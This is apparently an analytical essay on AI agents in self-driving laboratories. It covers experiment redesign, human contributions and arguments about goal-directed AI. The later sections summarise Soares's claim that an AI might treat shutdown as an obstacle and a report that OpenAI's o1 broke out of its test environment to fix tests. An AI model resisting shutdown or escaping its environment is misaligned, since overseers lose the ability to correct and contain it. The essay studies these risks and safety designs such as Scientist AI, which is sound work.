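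Nearly seven in eight trials apparently failed before a protocol was sent to the laboratory. Xu and colleagues, who cite the study, note that 24.9 per cent of the 607 protocols sent were executable. That is about 151 protocols, or 3.3 per cent of all trials.

The agents then had five rounds of feedback. They made local adjustments but did not redesign the workflow or the analytical method. A local adjustment might be a smaller volume or a longer wait, while a new analytical method might be using a chromatograph to separate the products because their colours overlap.

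This is the most direct evidence that agents fail to redesign, but it does not establish why. An agent that cannot yet produce a runnable workflow has little reason to ask whether the workflow's final measurement is the right one, and it could easily spend five rounds getting the workflow to run. The study also dates from July 2026, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models released later that year.

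Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, made at least a small change of workflow on a different bench, in the gel-making task at Notre Dame. It was controlling the robot arm when a lid that should have been in the gripper did not reach its mould. The model saw in the camera images that the lid was on the bench and picked it up again, then added a test lift to confirm the grip before moving it. It handled the second lid in the same way, and that lid went on at the first attempt. Adding a check because an earlier step failed is replanning at the second of the three levels, although the chemistry and the measurement stayed the same.

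A redesign counts in an agent's favour only if it depends on the results. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested AILA, a set of language-model agents that operate an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The agents sometimes departed from their instructions, which Zhu and Cai call "sleepwalking" in their review. An observer who only counted changes of plan might mistake this for initiative. A fair test therefore has to include cases where the right response is to leave the plan alone.

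### Who added the controls in Google's laboratory?

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, summarises an October 2026 Google blog post about a prototype that does more than adjust a protocol. The AI system designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot, and uses the results to revise the next designs. In a screen involving myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, the system once appeared to have found a better molecule, but controls showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

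The importance of this episode depends on who added the controls, which Zhang's account leaves unclear. If the system added them, it designed a test that could show its apparent success was wrong. A-Lab's software never did this, because it stopped as soon as its score was high enough. If Google's staff added them, people redesigned the experiment, and the system only responded to a clear negative result, as Sonnet 4.6 did. Google says that researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, so they had several opportunities to ask for a control.

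*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), Google's own paper on the underlying software, is more precise about who did what, but it covers only tests with coloured dyes. It describes VERID, which keeps an up-to-date model of everything on the robot's bench and simulates each block of commands before the robot runs it.

In one test, the agent had to dilute four dyes eleven times, halving the concentration at each step. The plate reader showed that most of the dyes were becoming only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker per step. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suggested poor mixing as the cause. A human operator then watched video taken from the side of the plate and found two causes. The pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried over about 69 per cent of the dye instead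 of 50. Some tips were also pressed against the floor of the well and partly blocked. The agent rewrote the procedure to keep the tips 1.5 millimetres above the floor and to mix from bottom to top, and the dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

The agent did more by itself in a second test, which required bringing four dye stocks to target concentrations. It worked out that the 15.7-millilitre troughs did not leave enough room to dilute a stock of unknown concentration to the required 12 millilitres, so it planned to top up each trough, measure the dye, remove some, and dilute the rest. When the simulator rejected a move because eight pipette tips would not fit into a trough, the agent switched to seven. The operator decided which limitations to accept and which to try to overcome, and the agent traced the causes of the latter without help.

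The second test shows that an agent can reorganise a workflow when it has an accurate description of the equipment. But the reasons for that change came from the dimensions of the troughs, which were available before the experiment began. In the dilution test, where the reason for a change was a surprising result, the agent flagged the problem and a person diagnosed it.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

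A test by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, is designed to produce surprising results. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, an AI scientist that experiments in five simulated worlds. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours.

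Albert consists of separate calls to a language model in different roles. After initial exploration, a "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and ways to test them, a "Director" chooses one, and a "Technician" runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the Director judges the theory complete. A log and a compressed summary carry the findings from one cycle to the next.

In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scores somewhat overstate how well the models did, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules.

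Rowstron and Chadha (2026) explain in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* that ordinary scientific intuition can mislead an agent in these worlds, so it has to notice anomalies and reject attractive but false ideas. A model that finds all five rules must have changed its experiments in response to the results. The newest models of mid-2026 therefore had some of the skill that redesign requires. But Albert's instruments were fixed and measured the world as intended, so the agent never had to decide that a method of measurement was unsuitable.

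ARIA also gave Albert the more practical task of finding the best material it could make from 40 compounds while paying for each experiment. In some versions, Albert could save advice about strategy, but not specific recipes, for later runs. Across 50 runs of each version, neither this memory nor the ability to write code automatically helped much.

### Missing skill or a missing goal

An agent might keep adjusting an experiment that needs redesigning for either of two main reasons. It may lack the skill or knowledge to see that the method is failing or to think of a better one. Or it may have the skill but lack a goal that carries over from round to round. In that case, each round is a small job, such as fixing the last protocol, and no part of the system checks whether the fixes together still serve the original aim.

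The best evidence that agents lack the skill comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form hypotheses, such as when identifying the ions in a solution from a limited supply.

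They also tested each model's knowledge and reasoning separately, and used the scores to predict its success as an agent. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explained. The scaffold, meaning the software that prompts the language model and passes it the results, accounted for 1.5 per cent.

In a further experiment that bears more directly on the two explanations, the team gave agents the opening steps of an earlier, successful attempt at the same task. If agents only needed to be set on the right course, these steps should have helped. One or two steps were enough in tasks with a known procedure, but in most of the harder domains, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that they could not work out the next step even from a good position.

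Ríos-García and colleagues also labelled the reasoning in a sample of runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of these runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

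These percentages may already be out of date. In Owkin's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little from results, while its successor gained a great deal. Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the labels, which describe only what the agents wrote down, and an agent can use a result without mentioning it.

The low figure for scaffolds does not rule out a missing goal either. The team compared two scaffolds, one that prompts the model to reason in writing between actions and one that only gives it tools. Both add each result to a continuing conversation, so the comparison does not test what happens when an objective is lost between rounds.

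Some evidence suggests that the structure around a model can affect whether it updates its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own investigation and spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When a protocol made it record each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief, the agent went through the full cycle. A model may therefore leave out a step that it can carry out when prompted, though this result does not show that the extra step led to better experiments.

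Owkin's running list of hypotheses is the closest thing in these studies to a purpose carried across rounds. At each round, the model marked its hypotheses as active, weakened or abandoned, and the next prompt included the updated list. The agent with the list found only 2.1 more hits per campaign than the agent without it. The first agent was also given ten extra measurements for each gene, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the list.

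Missing skill is the better supported explanation. In Owkin's study, a better model with the same prompts and memory raised the gain from results from negligible to large. The agents in the 45-workstation laboratory mostly failed to write workflows that could run, which is also a problem of skill. But all this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied only whether the original goal carried over while keeping the model and its knowledge the same.

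### An experiment that would separate them

*ChemWorld* (2026) describes a platform that would suit such an experiment. It simulates chemical processes and lets researchers change the hidden laws, operating conditions and instruments, then replay what an agent did. Because the laws can be new, a model could not rely on remembered answers.

Suppose an agent has to raise the yield of a product, and its starting workflow estimates yield from the colour of the mixture. In half of the simulated worlds, a by-product has the same colour, so the recipes that look best often produce the wrong substance. There are signs of this in the data, such as apparent yields above 100 per cent. A chromatograph that can tell the two substances apart is available at extra cost. In the other half, the colour is reliable, so paying for the chromatograph would waste money.

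The same model would then work under five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives in each round |
|---|---|
| Repair | The last protocol and its result, with a request to improve the protocol |
| Repair with advice | The same, plus expert advice on how colour measurements can mislead and what the alternatives are |
| Repair with objective | The same as plain repair, plus the original objective |
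| Full record | The objective and every protocol, result and written reason so far, given to a fresh copy of the model |
| One session | The same information as the full record, but the model works in a single session throughout |

The measure of success should reward an agent for changing the method only when it needs changing:

$$R=P(\text{switch}\mid\text{colour misleads})-P(\text{switch}\mid\text{colour is reliable})$$

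An agent that switches to the chromatograph in 60 per cent of the misleading worlds and 50 per cent of the reliable ones scores only 0.10, because most of its switching does not depend on the results. If it switched in only 5 per cent of the reliable worlds, it would score 0.55. As a further check, researchers could show the agent results from a different world in some runs, as Gupta and colleagues did with genes. An agent that had been responding to the evidence should then score close to zero.

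If the agent lacks skill, advice should raise its score and a reminder of the objective should not. If it has the skill but loses track of the goal between rounds, the reminder alone should be enough. If only the full record helps, that would suggest the agent lacked history, since a single result may not reveal a pattern that is obvious over ten. If no single addition helps, the next step would be to combine the advice with the full record, because the agent could lack both skill and history.

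The comparison between the last two conditions is the most relevant to persistent goal-directedness. If a fresh copy reading the full record redesigns the experiment as often as a model working in one session, a written objective is enough and no component has to maintain the goal over time. Owkin's agents and Albert both worked from written records in this way, so similar rates seem more likely. A clear, repeatable advantage for the single session would be evidence that the session retained something useful that the record lacked, possibly a lasting goal.

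## How much of the persistence comes from people?

In each condition of that experiment, software gives the model its goal at the start of the round. In published campaigns, people often do part of this work, and short descriptions of the loop tend to leave them out. Smith and colleagues, for instance, write that people in the Ginkgo campaign mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. Their list of contributions credits 26 people, one of whom did two jobs: eight loaded the machines and did manual experiments, five prepared reagent stocks, eight made lysate and six monitored the laboratory remotely. The list doesn't include how many hours they spent on the campaign.

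### Measuring how long a laboratory runs alone

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposes seven measures that every self-driving laboratory should report. Five cover speed, precision, use of materials, the range of possible experiments and the efficiency of the search. The other two, degree of autonomy (which has four levels) and operational lifetime, concern people.

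| Degree | What people do |
|---|---|
| Piecewise | Carry each result to the algorithm and each new choice back to the equipment |
| Semi-closed loop | Do one or more steps in the cycle, such as taking a measurement or resetting the equipment |
| Closed loop | Nothing during the cycle |
| Self-motivated | Nothing, and the system also sets its own scientific objectives |

In 2024, Volk and Abolhasani knew of no platform that had reached the last degree of autonomy. They also see advantages in the first degree, because a person who transfers the data can filter out faulty conditions and fix problems. Such a person might have caught the failed droplet measurements that misled Möller and colleagues' optimiser.

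Operational lifetime is how long a platform can keep doing experiments. Volk and Abolhasani recommend reporting both the time a platform has actually run (demonstrated) and the time it could run (theoretical), each with and without human help. Most reactors that work with tiny volumes of liquid have demonstrated lifetimes of a few hours, although many could in theory run indefinitely if the chemicals never ran out.

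Their worked example is AlphaFlow, the droplet laboratory that plans four additions ahead. One of its starting chemicals degrades within two days, so someone had to make a fresh batch that often. Apart from that, AlphaFlow could run for a month without stopping or needing to be cleaned. Its demonstrated lifetime is two days unassisted and up to a month assisted. A 30-day run would need 14 fresh batches after the first. A bigger bottle would not reduce that number, because the chemical would still degrade.

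These figures measure how often AlphaFlow needed help, but not what kind of help it needed. Making a fresh batch means following a recipe on a schedule. The team's order to stop exploring changed the software's goal, but it doesn't affect either lifetime, because the machine could have kept running without it.

### Why a single level is misleading

Scales of autonomy also define the top level differently. In the 2025 review *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, the highest level, A5, requires complete physical independence, including self-maintenance and handling safety hazards. Volk and Abolhasani's highest level requires a system to choose its own objectives. A laboratory that cleaned and repaired itself for a year while tuning one temperature could reach A5 but rank only as closed-loop on Volk and Abolhasani's scale.

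The Toronto model chose what to measure next, but people had filled the plate by hand. The system is closed-loop if the loop includes only measuring wells and choosing the next one, but semi-closed at best if it also includes making the samples.

A single measure of how much human help a laboratory needs cannot distinguish help with moving things from help with deciding what to do. A laboratory that follows a fixed protocol overnight needs no help until morning, but people made all its decisions in advance. Another laboratory may plan its own experiments but stop every hour until someone moves a tray.

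### Three changes in 25,387 experiments

*Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually precise dates for some of the human decisions in a campaign at Boston University. Five 3D printers made small plastic shells, and a robot arm weighed each shell and placed it in a machine that crushed it. A Bayesian optimiser chose the designs. The campaign took two years and 25,387 experiments, of which 13,250 gave valid data. Experiments were running for about 60 per cent of the two years.

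The team wanted shells that absorb a lot of energy without passing on a damaging force, as the padding in a helmet should. They measured this as an efficiency:

$$K_s=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\int_0^{\varepsilon_t}\sigma(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here σ is the stress on the shell and ε is how far the machine has compressed it, as a fraction of its height. The threshold σ<sub>*t*</sub> is the highest stress that the protected object can bear, and ε<sub>*t*</sub> is the compression at which the stress first exceeds it. A perfect shell would hold the stress at the threshold until the shell was flat, and would score 100 per cent.

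Snapp and colleagues highlight three occasions on which people looked at the laboratory's progress and changed something.

| Experiment | What people noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | Shells could score badly for several different reasons | Recorded each shell's efficiency at its own best threshold, along with that threshold | 45% to 55% |
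| 15,678 | Many plastic shells had the right mass but the wrong height | Let these shells cool before the robot removed them from the printer | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The optimiser's model predicted too little for the best shells | Trained the model only on results close to the best one | 70.6% to 75.2% |

The best efficiency rose by 30.2 points between the first and last of these figures, and 22.6 of those points, about three-quarters, came in the jumps that followed the three changes. Nobody ran the campaign without the changes for comparison, so the optimiser might have made some of these gains anyway. The three-quarters share also leaves out other things people did, such as adding new plastics and steering the search towards low-density designs. Even so, the three changes probably had a large effect, though they would add very little to a count of human visits over 25,387 experiments.

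The first change is the most interesting because it corrected the score itself. Until experiment 4,829, the optimiser scored every shell at one fixed stress threshold, so it could have rejected an excellent shape merely because the plastic was too soft or too stiff for that threshold. Suppose a shell crushes at a steady stress of 1 megapascal until it is 80 per cent compressed, and then stiffens sharply. At a threshold of 1 megapascal it scores 80 per cent, which would have beaten the previous record of 71.8 per cent, held by balsa wood. The same shell scores about 40 per cent at a threshold of 2 megapascals and almost nothing at 0.5.

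### A complaint in a notebook and an order to measure everything

In the Ginkgo campaign, GPT-5 identified a problem that only people could fix. In its early notebook entries, it reported too much variation between wells that were supposed to be identical. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) exceeded 40 per cent. In response, staff diluted three of the stock solutions so that the dispenser could transfer them more accurately. To reduce settling, they also switched to a maltodextrin with shorter chains and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline. They tested the new stocks by hand. The median variation on a plate fell to 17 per cent.

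This reduced the uncertainty in each recipe's average from 20 per cent to 8.5 per cent, since with four wells per recipe the uncertainty is half the coefficient of variation. At the old level of variation, the same precision would have required about 22 wells per recipe. GPT-5 could not change the stocks, so the improvement depended on someone reading its notes and deciding that the problem was worth time at the bench.

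Liu and colleagues report that the Toronto researcher stepped in about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, asking the model to measure every well and raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step meant to protect that record. The model could still choose the order and the repeats, but it could no longer leave a well out.

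The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough. The instruction to measure everything mattered more, because it turned a search for the best well into a survey of the plate. It also produced the complete dataset that Liu and colleagues later used for their replays. After the last injection, the researcher asked for another attempt at two wells that had given no usable data. The model resubmitted one of them, but the software rejected the request because someone was operating the instrument directly, and neither well had a result when the campaign ended.

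### Six kinds of help

These cases, with some from other laboratories, cover most of the ways in which people keep a campaign going.

| Kind of help | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The Ginkgo and OpenAI team chose to minimise the total cost per gram, because earlier work had already cut the cost of the reagents. The Boston team changed how it scored a shell. |
| Stocking reagents | Someone made a fresh batch for AlphaFlow every two days. Ginkgo's staff bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. |
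| Repairing faults | A student answered A-Lab's alerts at night. |
| Changing the method | Ginkgo's staff reformulated the stocks. The Boston team cooled the shells and retrained the model on fewer results. |
| Extending the budget | The Toronto researcher raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30. |
| Judging the result | Three chemists checked the Toronto model's identification of the dye, and the team made a pure sample to confirm it. The Boston team confirmed which shells had failed to print. |

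### Are these only gaps in the engineering?

One could reply that most of this help is temporary, because laboratories will get automated stores, better robots and better fault handling. The argument is convincing for stocking and for many repairs. AlphaFlow, for example, needs a timer and a machine that can prepare one chemical, and neither has to represent the campaign's purpose.

A change of method can also be scripted once someone has worked out what to do. In the Boston laboratory, someone had to infer from a plastic shell's correct mass and wrong height that it had printed properly and then lost its shape. After the team told the laboratory to cool plastic shells, nobody had to notice that problem again. The problem with the Ginkgo stocks also had to be diagnosed. The aim stayed the same in both cases, so a language model called only to find the cause might have succeeded, given the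 data and some way to test possible explanations.

The third Boston change is already close to automatic. In *Driving school for self-driving labs*, Snapp and Brown (2023) use the same campaign to teach operators which settings to adjust and which graphs to watch. One graph plots the model's predictions against the measured results. When the model was trained on all 13,250 valid results, its predictions levelled off at an efficiency of about 70 per cent, so it underestimated anything better. Training it on 4,060 results near the best one largely corrected this, but training it on only 410 made its predictions worse again. Existing algorithms can narrow the data in a similar way, and a script could detect the levelling-off.

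Snapp and Brown think that hands-off operation is reasonable for a few days but increasingly unrealistic over weeks and months. They list six settings for people to revisit:

- the range of designs to search;
- the measure of performance;
- the type of model;
- the rule for scoring candidates;
- the method of finding the highest-scoring candidate;
- the data used to train the model.

They suggest that reinforcement learning could one day adjust these settings too. This should work for five of the six, because a program can try a different model or range and see whether performance improves. The sixth, the measure of performance, is much harder. A program that had learned to raise efficiency at one fixed threshold would have no grounds for preferring another measure, because that score would have been its only standard of success. Someone would first have to give it a broader standard, such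 as finding shapes that protect well at any stress, and could then check whether the current score still fits.

A few entries in the table did require someone to ask whether the campaign still served its purpose. The Boston team had to ask whether its score picked out good shells, and the Toronto researcher had to decide that a complete plate was worth more than a quick answer. Ginkgo's choice of total cost is another example. Since lysate and DNA already made up most of the total, a campaign that kept lowering only the cost of the reagents could have succeeded by its own measure while saving very little.

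Such questions are also likely to arise in catalysis. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) summarises an argument by two of the institute's researchers, Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter, that laboratories would gain more from new tests designed for automation than from robots that speed up the existing steps. Testing is usually the slowest step in developing a catalyst, they argue, because researchers must watch how it degrades in the reactor over a long time. But a quicker test, perhaps at a higher temperature, may favour catalysts that survive the test and then fail in the reactor, and an optimiser that receives only the test scores has no way to detect this.

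Scheurer and Reuter conclude that AI can choose the best experiments within a framework but cannot yet question the framework or redefine the scientific question, so people need to keep a control function inside the loop. Their claim that AI cannot question the framework now looks too strong. Möller and colleagues' language model did so in a small way when it judged that a target was out of reach and recommended different ingredients. Scheurer and Reuter's practical advice, that AI systems should respond reliably when people alter the loop during a campaign, holds up better. The Toronto interface shows why this matters, because it had no approved way to make such a change.

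The restart test from the background section also applies to the people. A stand-in with only the campaign record could have made AlphaFlow's next batch on time. In Toronto, the stand-in would have found an objective, a list of wells and a limit of 20 injections, but little reason to ask for the whole plate. That part of the campaign's direction came from the researcher. If the record had also stated why a complete plate would be useful, the model could have proposed the change itself and asked for approval.

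## Does open-ended research need a system with lasting goals of its own?

In Toronto and Boston, part of each campaign's direction came from people who knew why the result mattered but had not written down all of their reasons. An AI scientist working without such people might need a lasting goal of its own. This question matters most in open-ended research, which can last for months and has no fixed measure of success. Two influential essays argue that systems good at long, hard tasks will be agents, while other researchers have proposed ways of doing science without agents.

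### The argument from obstacles

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes the argument in four steps in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023).

1. Long tasks take place in a large, partly unobserved world, so they run into obstacles that nobody planned for.
2. A system that completes such tasks reliably must return to the same target after each obstacle. If every obstacle sent it after something new, it would seldom arrive.
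3. A system that brings about one outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in the behaviourist sense. It acts as though it wants the outcome, whatever is happening inside it.
4. Reliable success at long tasks and this kind of wanting therefore come together.

Soares illustrates the third step with a blender. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree, and a strong chess program already does it to some extent.

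Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system's target may differ from the one its designers trained for or asked for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warmth and friends. Acting on these wants led to more descendants until humans invented birth control. An AI system might similarly pursue something that only partly overlaps with its assigned task, and might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

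Laboratory evidence strongly supports the first step, with reports of samples melting, a backlight shifting, and a rack being left in a centrifuge. People also cannot write out a response to every possible result in advance, since twenty experiments with ten possible results each have 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of results. Something therefore has to read the results as they arrive and choose what to do next.

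The second step holds for a laboratory as a whole, but no single component has to be solely responsible for returning to the goal. In Toronto, the record contained the target, and a model read it at the start of each turn. In Boston, people changed the score when it stopped identifying good shells.

The third step is a definition, and the Toronto laboratory as a whole met it overnight. We can infer little from that about the model inside the laboratory, which would probably have looked for the worst oxidant if someone had changed the stored objective. If people can change what a model works towards by editing one line of the record, they still control its goal. Soares's warning about shutdown applies only if a model's goal stays the same when its instructions change, and getting round obstacles is not enough to show that a model has such a goal.

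Other evidence has the same limit. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. This fits Soares's argument, although stronger models tend to do better on most tests. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares's later book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that AI systems become more driven as training makes them more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model found a new means to its goal, but within a single task.

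The tasks that models can complete are also getting longer. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Zhu and Cai point out that such measures use human time to indicate a task's difficulty, so they do not show how long a model can safely work unattended.

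### The argument from competition and learning

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agent AIs, which take actions themselves, will outcompete tool AIs, which give people information to act on, because agents are faster and learn better.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

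$$S=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

If people account for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double its speed. That makes removing the people very attractive, as Gwern notes for high-frequency trading.

The gain is often much smaller in a laboratory. Suppose a plate incubates for 20 hours, as in the Ginkgo campaign, a model takes an hour to process the results, and a person takes an hour to approve the next design. Removing the approval shortens the cycle from 22 hours to 21, which is less than 5 per cent. If the design also has to wait 12 hours for someone to arrive in the morning, removing that wait cuts the cycle from 34 hours to 22, or about 35 per cent. But in a three-month test of how a catalyst ages, a 12-hour wait adds only about half a per cent. Competition therefore gives laboratories good reason to automate fast cycles, but much less reason to remove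 people from slow research.

Gwern argues that a system learns better when it chooses its own data. Suppose a reaction starts somewhere between 0 and 100 °C and a chemist wants to know the temperature to within one degree. Testing every degree takes about 100 experiments, but testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only seven. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which the number of examples needed grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so given enough data, the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

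Gwern is right that choosing experiments based on earlier results is valuable, as self-driving laboratories have shown. But the essay uses "agent" very broadly, and its examples of useful agency include a neural network selecting which part of an image to examine more closely. The temperature search needs only a short script and the two ends of the remaining range. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to close the loop, but it does not show that any component needs a goal that lasts beyond the calculation.

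### Research as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could come as a set of services rather than a single agent. Each service would have a bounded task, and people would combine services to do larger jobs.

One of Drexler's examples is curing cancer. In an earlier paper, Soares imagined that a superintelligent system given this task might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, managing projects and reviewing competing proposals. Different systems could learn these tasks, and none would need "cure cancer" as its goal. Patients, doctors and regulators would still have a say, as the law already requires.

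Drexler divides engineering design in a similar way. One service discusses with a client what to build, and another turns the discussion into technical specifications. A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores the results, and a library stores useful designs for later projects. Selection also favours components that do only their assigned task, since anything else wastes effort.

People can participate in such a system by doing a step inside the loop, guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it by watching for reasons to intervene. Only participation has to slow the loop down. Drexler makes this distinction for basic research on AI, and says that work with direct effects on the world raises other concerns. The distinction still fits a laboratory well, where loading reagents is participation, changing a score is guidance, and watching the cameras is monitoring.

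The campaigns described so far are good evidence that research can be divided like this, at least when it has a fixed objective. They also show how this division can fail. In A-Lab, the program that matched X-ray patterns and the one that searched for recipes both worked as intended, but neither was designed to check that a good match meant the target was really there.

Another service could check how the others fit together, which would also be a bounded task, but whoever designs the check has to know what the services are meant to achieve together. Of the services Drexler describes, project management has the least laboratory evidence to support it, since agents in the 45-workstation test made local repairs but did not redesign their workflows. Drexler acknowledges that more research is needed to establish when a combination of services would start to behave like an agent.

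### A scientist that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a general AI system without goals, which they call Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system weighs the theories by how well they fit the data and how simple they are, and keeps several when there is not enough evidence to choose between them.

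Bengio and colleagues identify three properties of agents, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. An optimiser that seeks a high yield is therefore goal-directed. A classifier trained only to predict accurately is not, but it becomes so if its makers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. They add that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to track it. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such state, because its answer depends only on the current question and it keeps no memory of earlier ones.

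It could still help to choose experiments by estimating how much each one would reduce uncertainty about the theories. In symbols, the expected information gain from experiment *x* is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P(\theta\mid D)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(y\mid x,\theta)}\left[\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,\theta)}{P(y\mid x,D)}\right]$$

where θ is a theory, *y* is a possible result and *D* is the data so far. An experiment scores well if the theories disagree about what will happen.

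Suppose a reaction stops early, and two explanations are equally likely: the catalyst has died, or water has got in. Adding fresh catalyst would restart the reaction with probability 0.9 if the catalyst has died and 0.1 if water is the problem. The expected information gain from this test is 0.53 bits, about half of the one bit needed to settle the question. An optimiser might well run another recipe that had the same good chance of a record yield under both explanations, but the result would give no information about which explanation is right.

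There are far too many possible experiments to score each one, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the gain from imagined experiments. Producing each training example takes four steps.

1. An exploratory version of the current experiment generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system picks a relevant theory, with more probable theories more likely to come up.
3. It picks a result that this theory predicts for the experiment.
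4. It calculates how much more probable the result is under this theory than under all the theories together. The logarithm of that ratio is the number the network learns to estimate.

A second network then learns to propose experiments, proposing the more informative ones more often. A separate copy of Scientist AI checks the proposals for danger, and people carry out or simulate the approved experiments.

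This is a more general version of what Ross King's first Robot Scientist did in 2004 with a few genes and growth tests. By Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the experiment generator is goal-directed during a single calculation, because its choice depends on what each experiment is expected to reveal. It has no preference about which theory turns out to be true, and such a preference is what Bengio and colleagues most want to avoid.

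Information gain does not determine which questions are worth researching, though. Analysing a freezer full of unlabelled samples could yield a lot of information that nobody needs. Someone has to choose which theories are worth testing against each other, and in open-ended research that choice may change several times.

### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal argument that such a system would be safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the full argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

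Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that relies on two safeguards. Software first labels ordinary text as something that someone claimed, so the predictor has to explain the claim instead of adopting it. Training then scores predictions by how well they fit a fixed set of data, never by what happens after people use them. Bengio and colleagues call the second safeguard consequence invariance.

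Under certain assumptions, training is provably very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For example, suppose a harmful plan would get past the checks only if the predictor understated the danger on 20 separate questions. If it had a one in ten chance of doing so by accident on each question, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. A shared cause could produce all the errors together, so the proof has to assume that such coordinated patterns are rare among possible predictors and that training does not favour them. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or larger agents that use the predictor as a component.

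The method for labelling text is still only a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components. In September, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. The papers on LawZero's research page include an overview of the design and a study of how existing language models detect changes to their own internal activity. This is progress on theory and funding, but it does not yet show that a Scientist AI can run a laboratory campaign.

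A closed loop also seems to conflict with the design. If the predictor's proposals determine which experiments people run, and it then trains on the results, its training data are no longer independent of its outputs. The results could instead be included in the next question, leaving the predictor unchanged. But the 2025 paper warns that someone could turn a system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back to it in this way. To address this, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 to put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit, and to have the predictor check that code's actions. In a laboratory, the orchestrator and the campaign record would contain the goal, much as they did in Toronto.

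### When each result takes weeks

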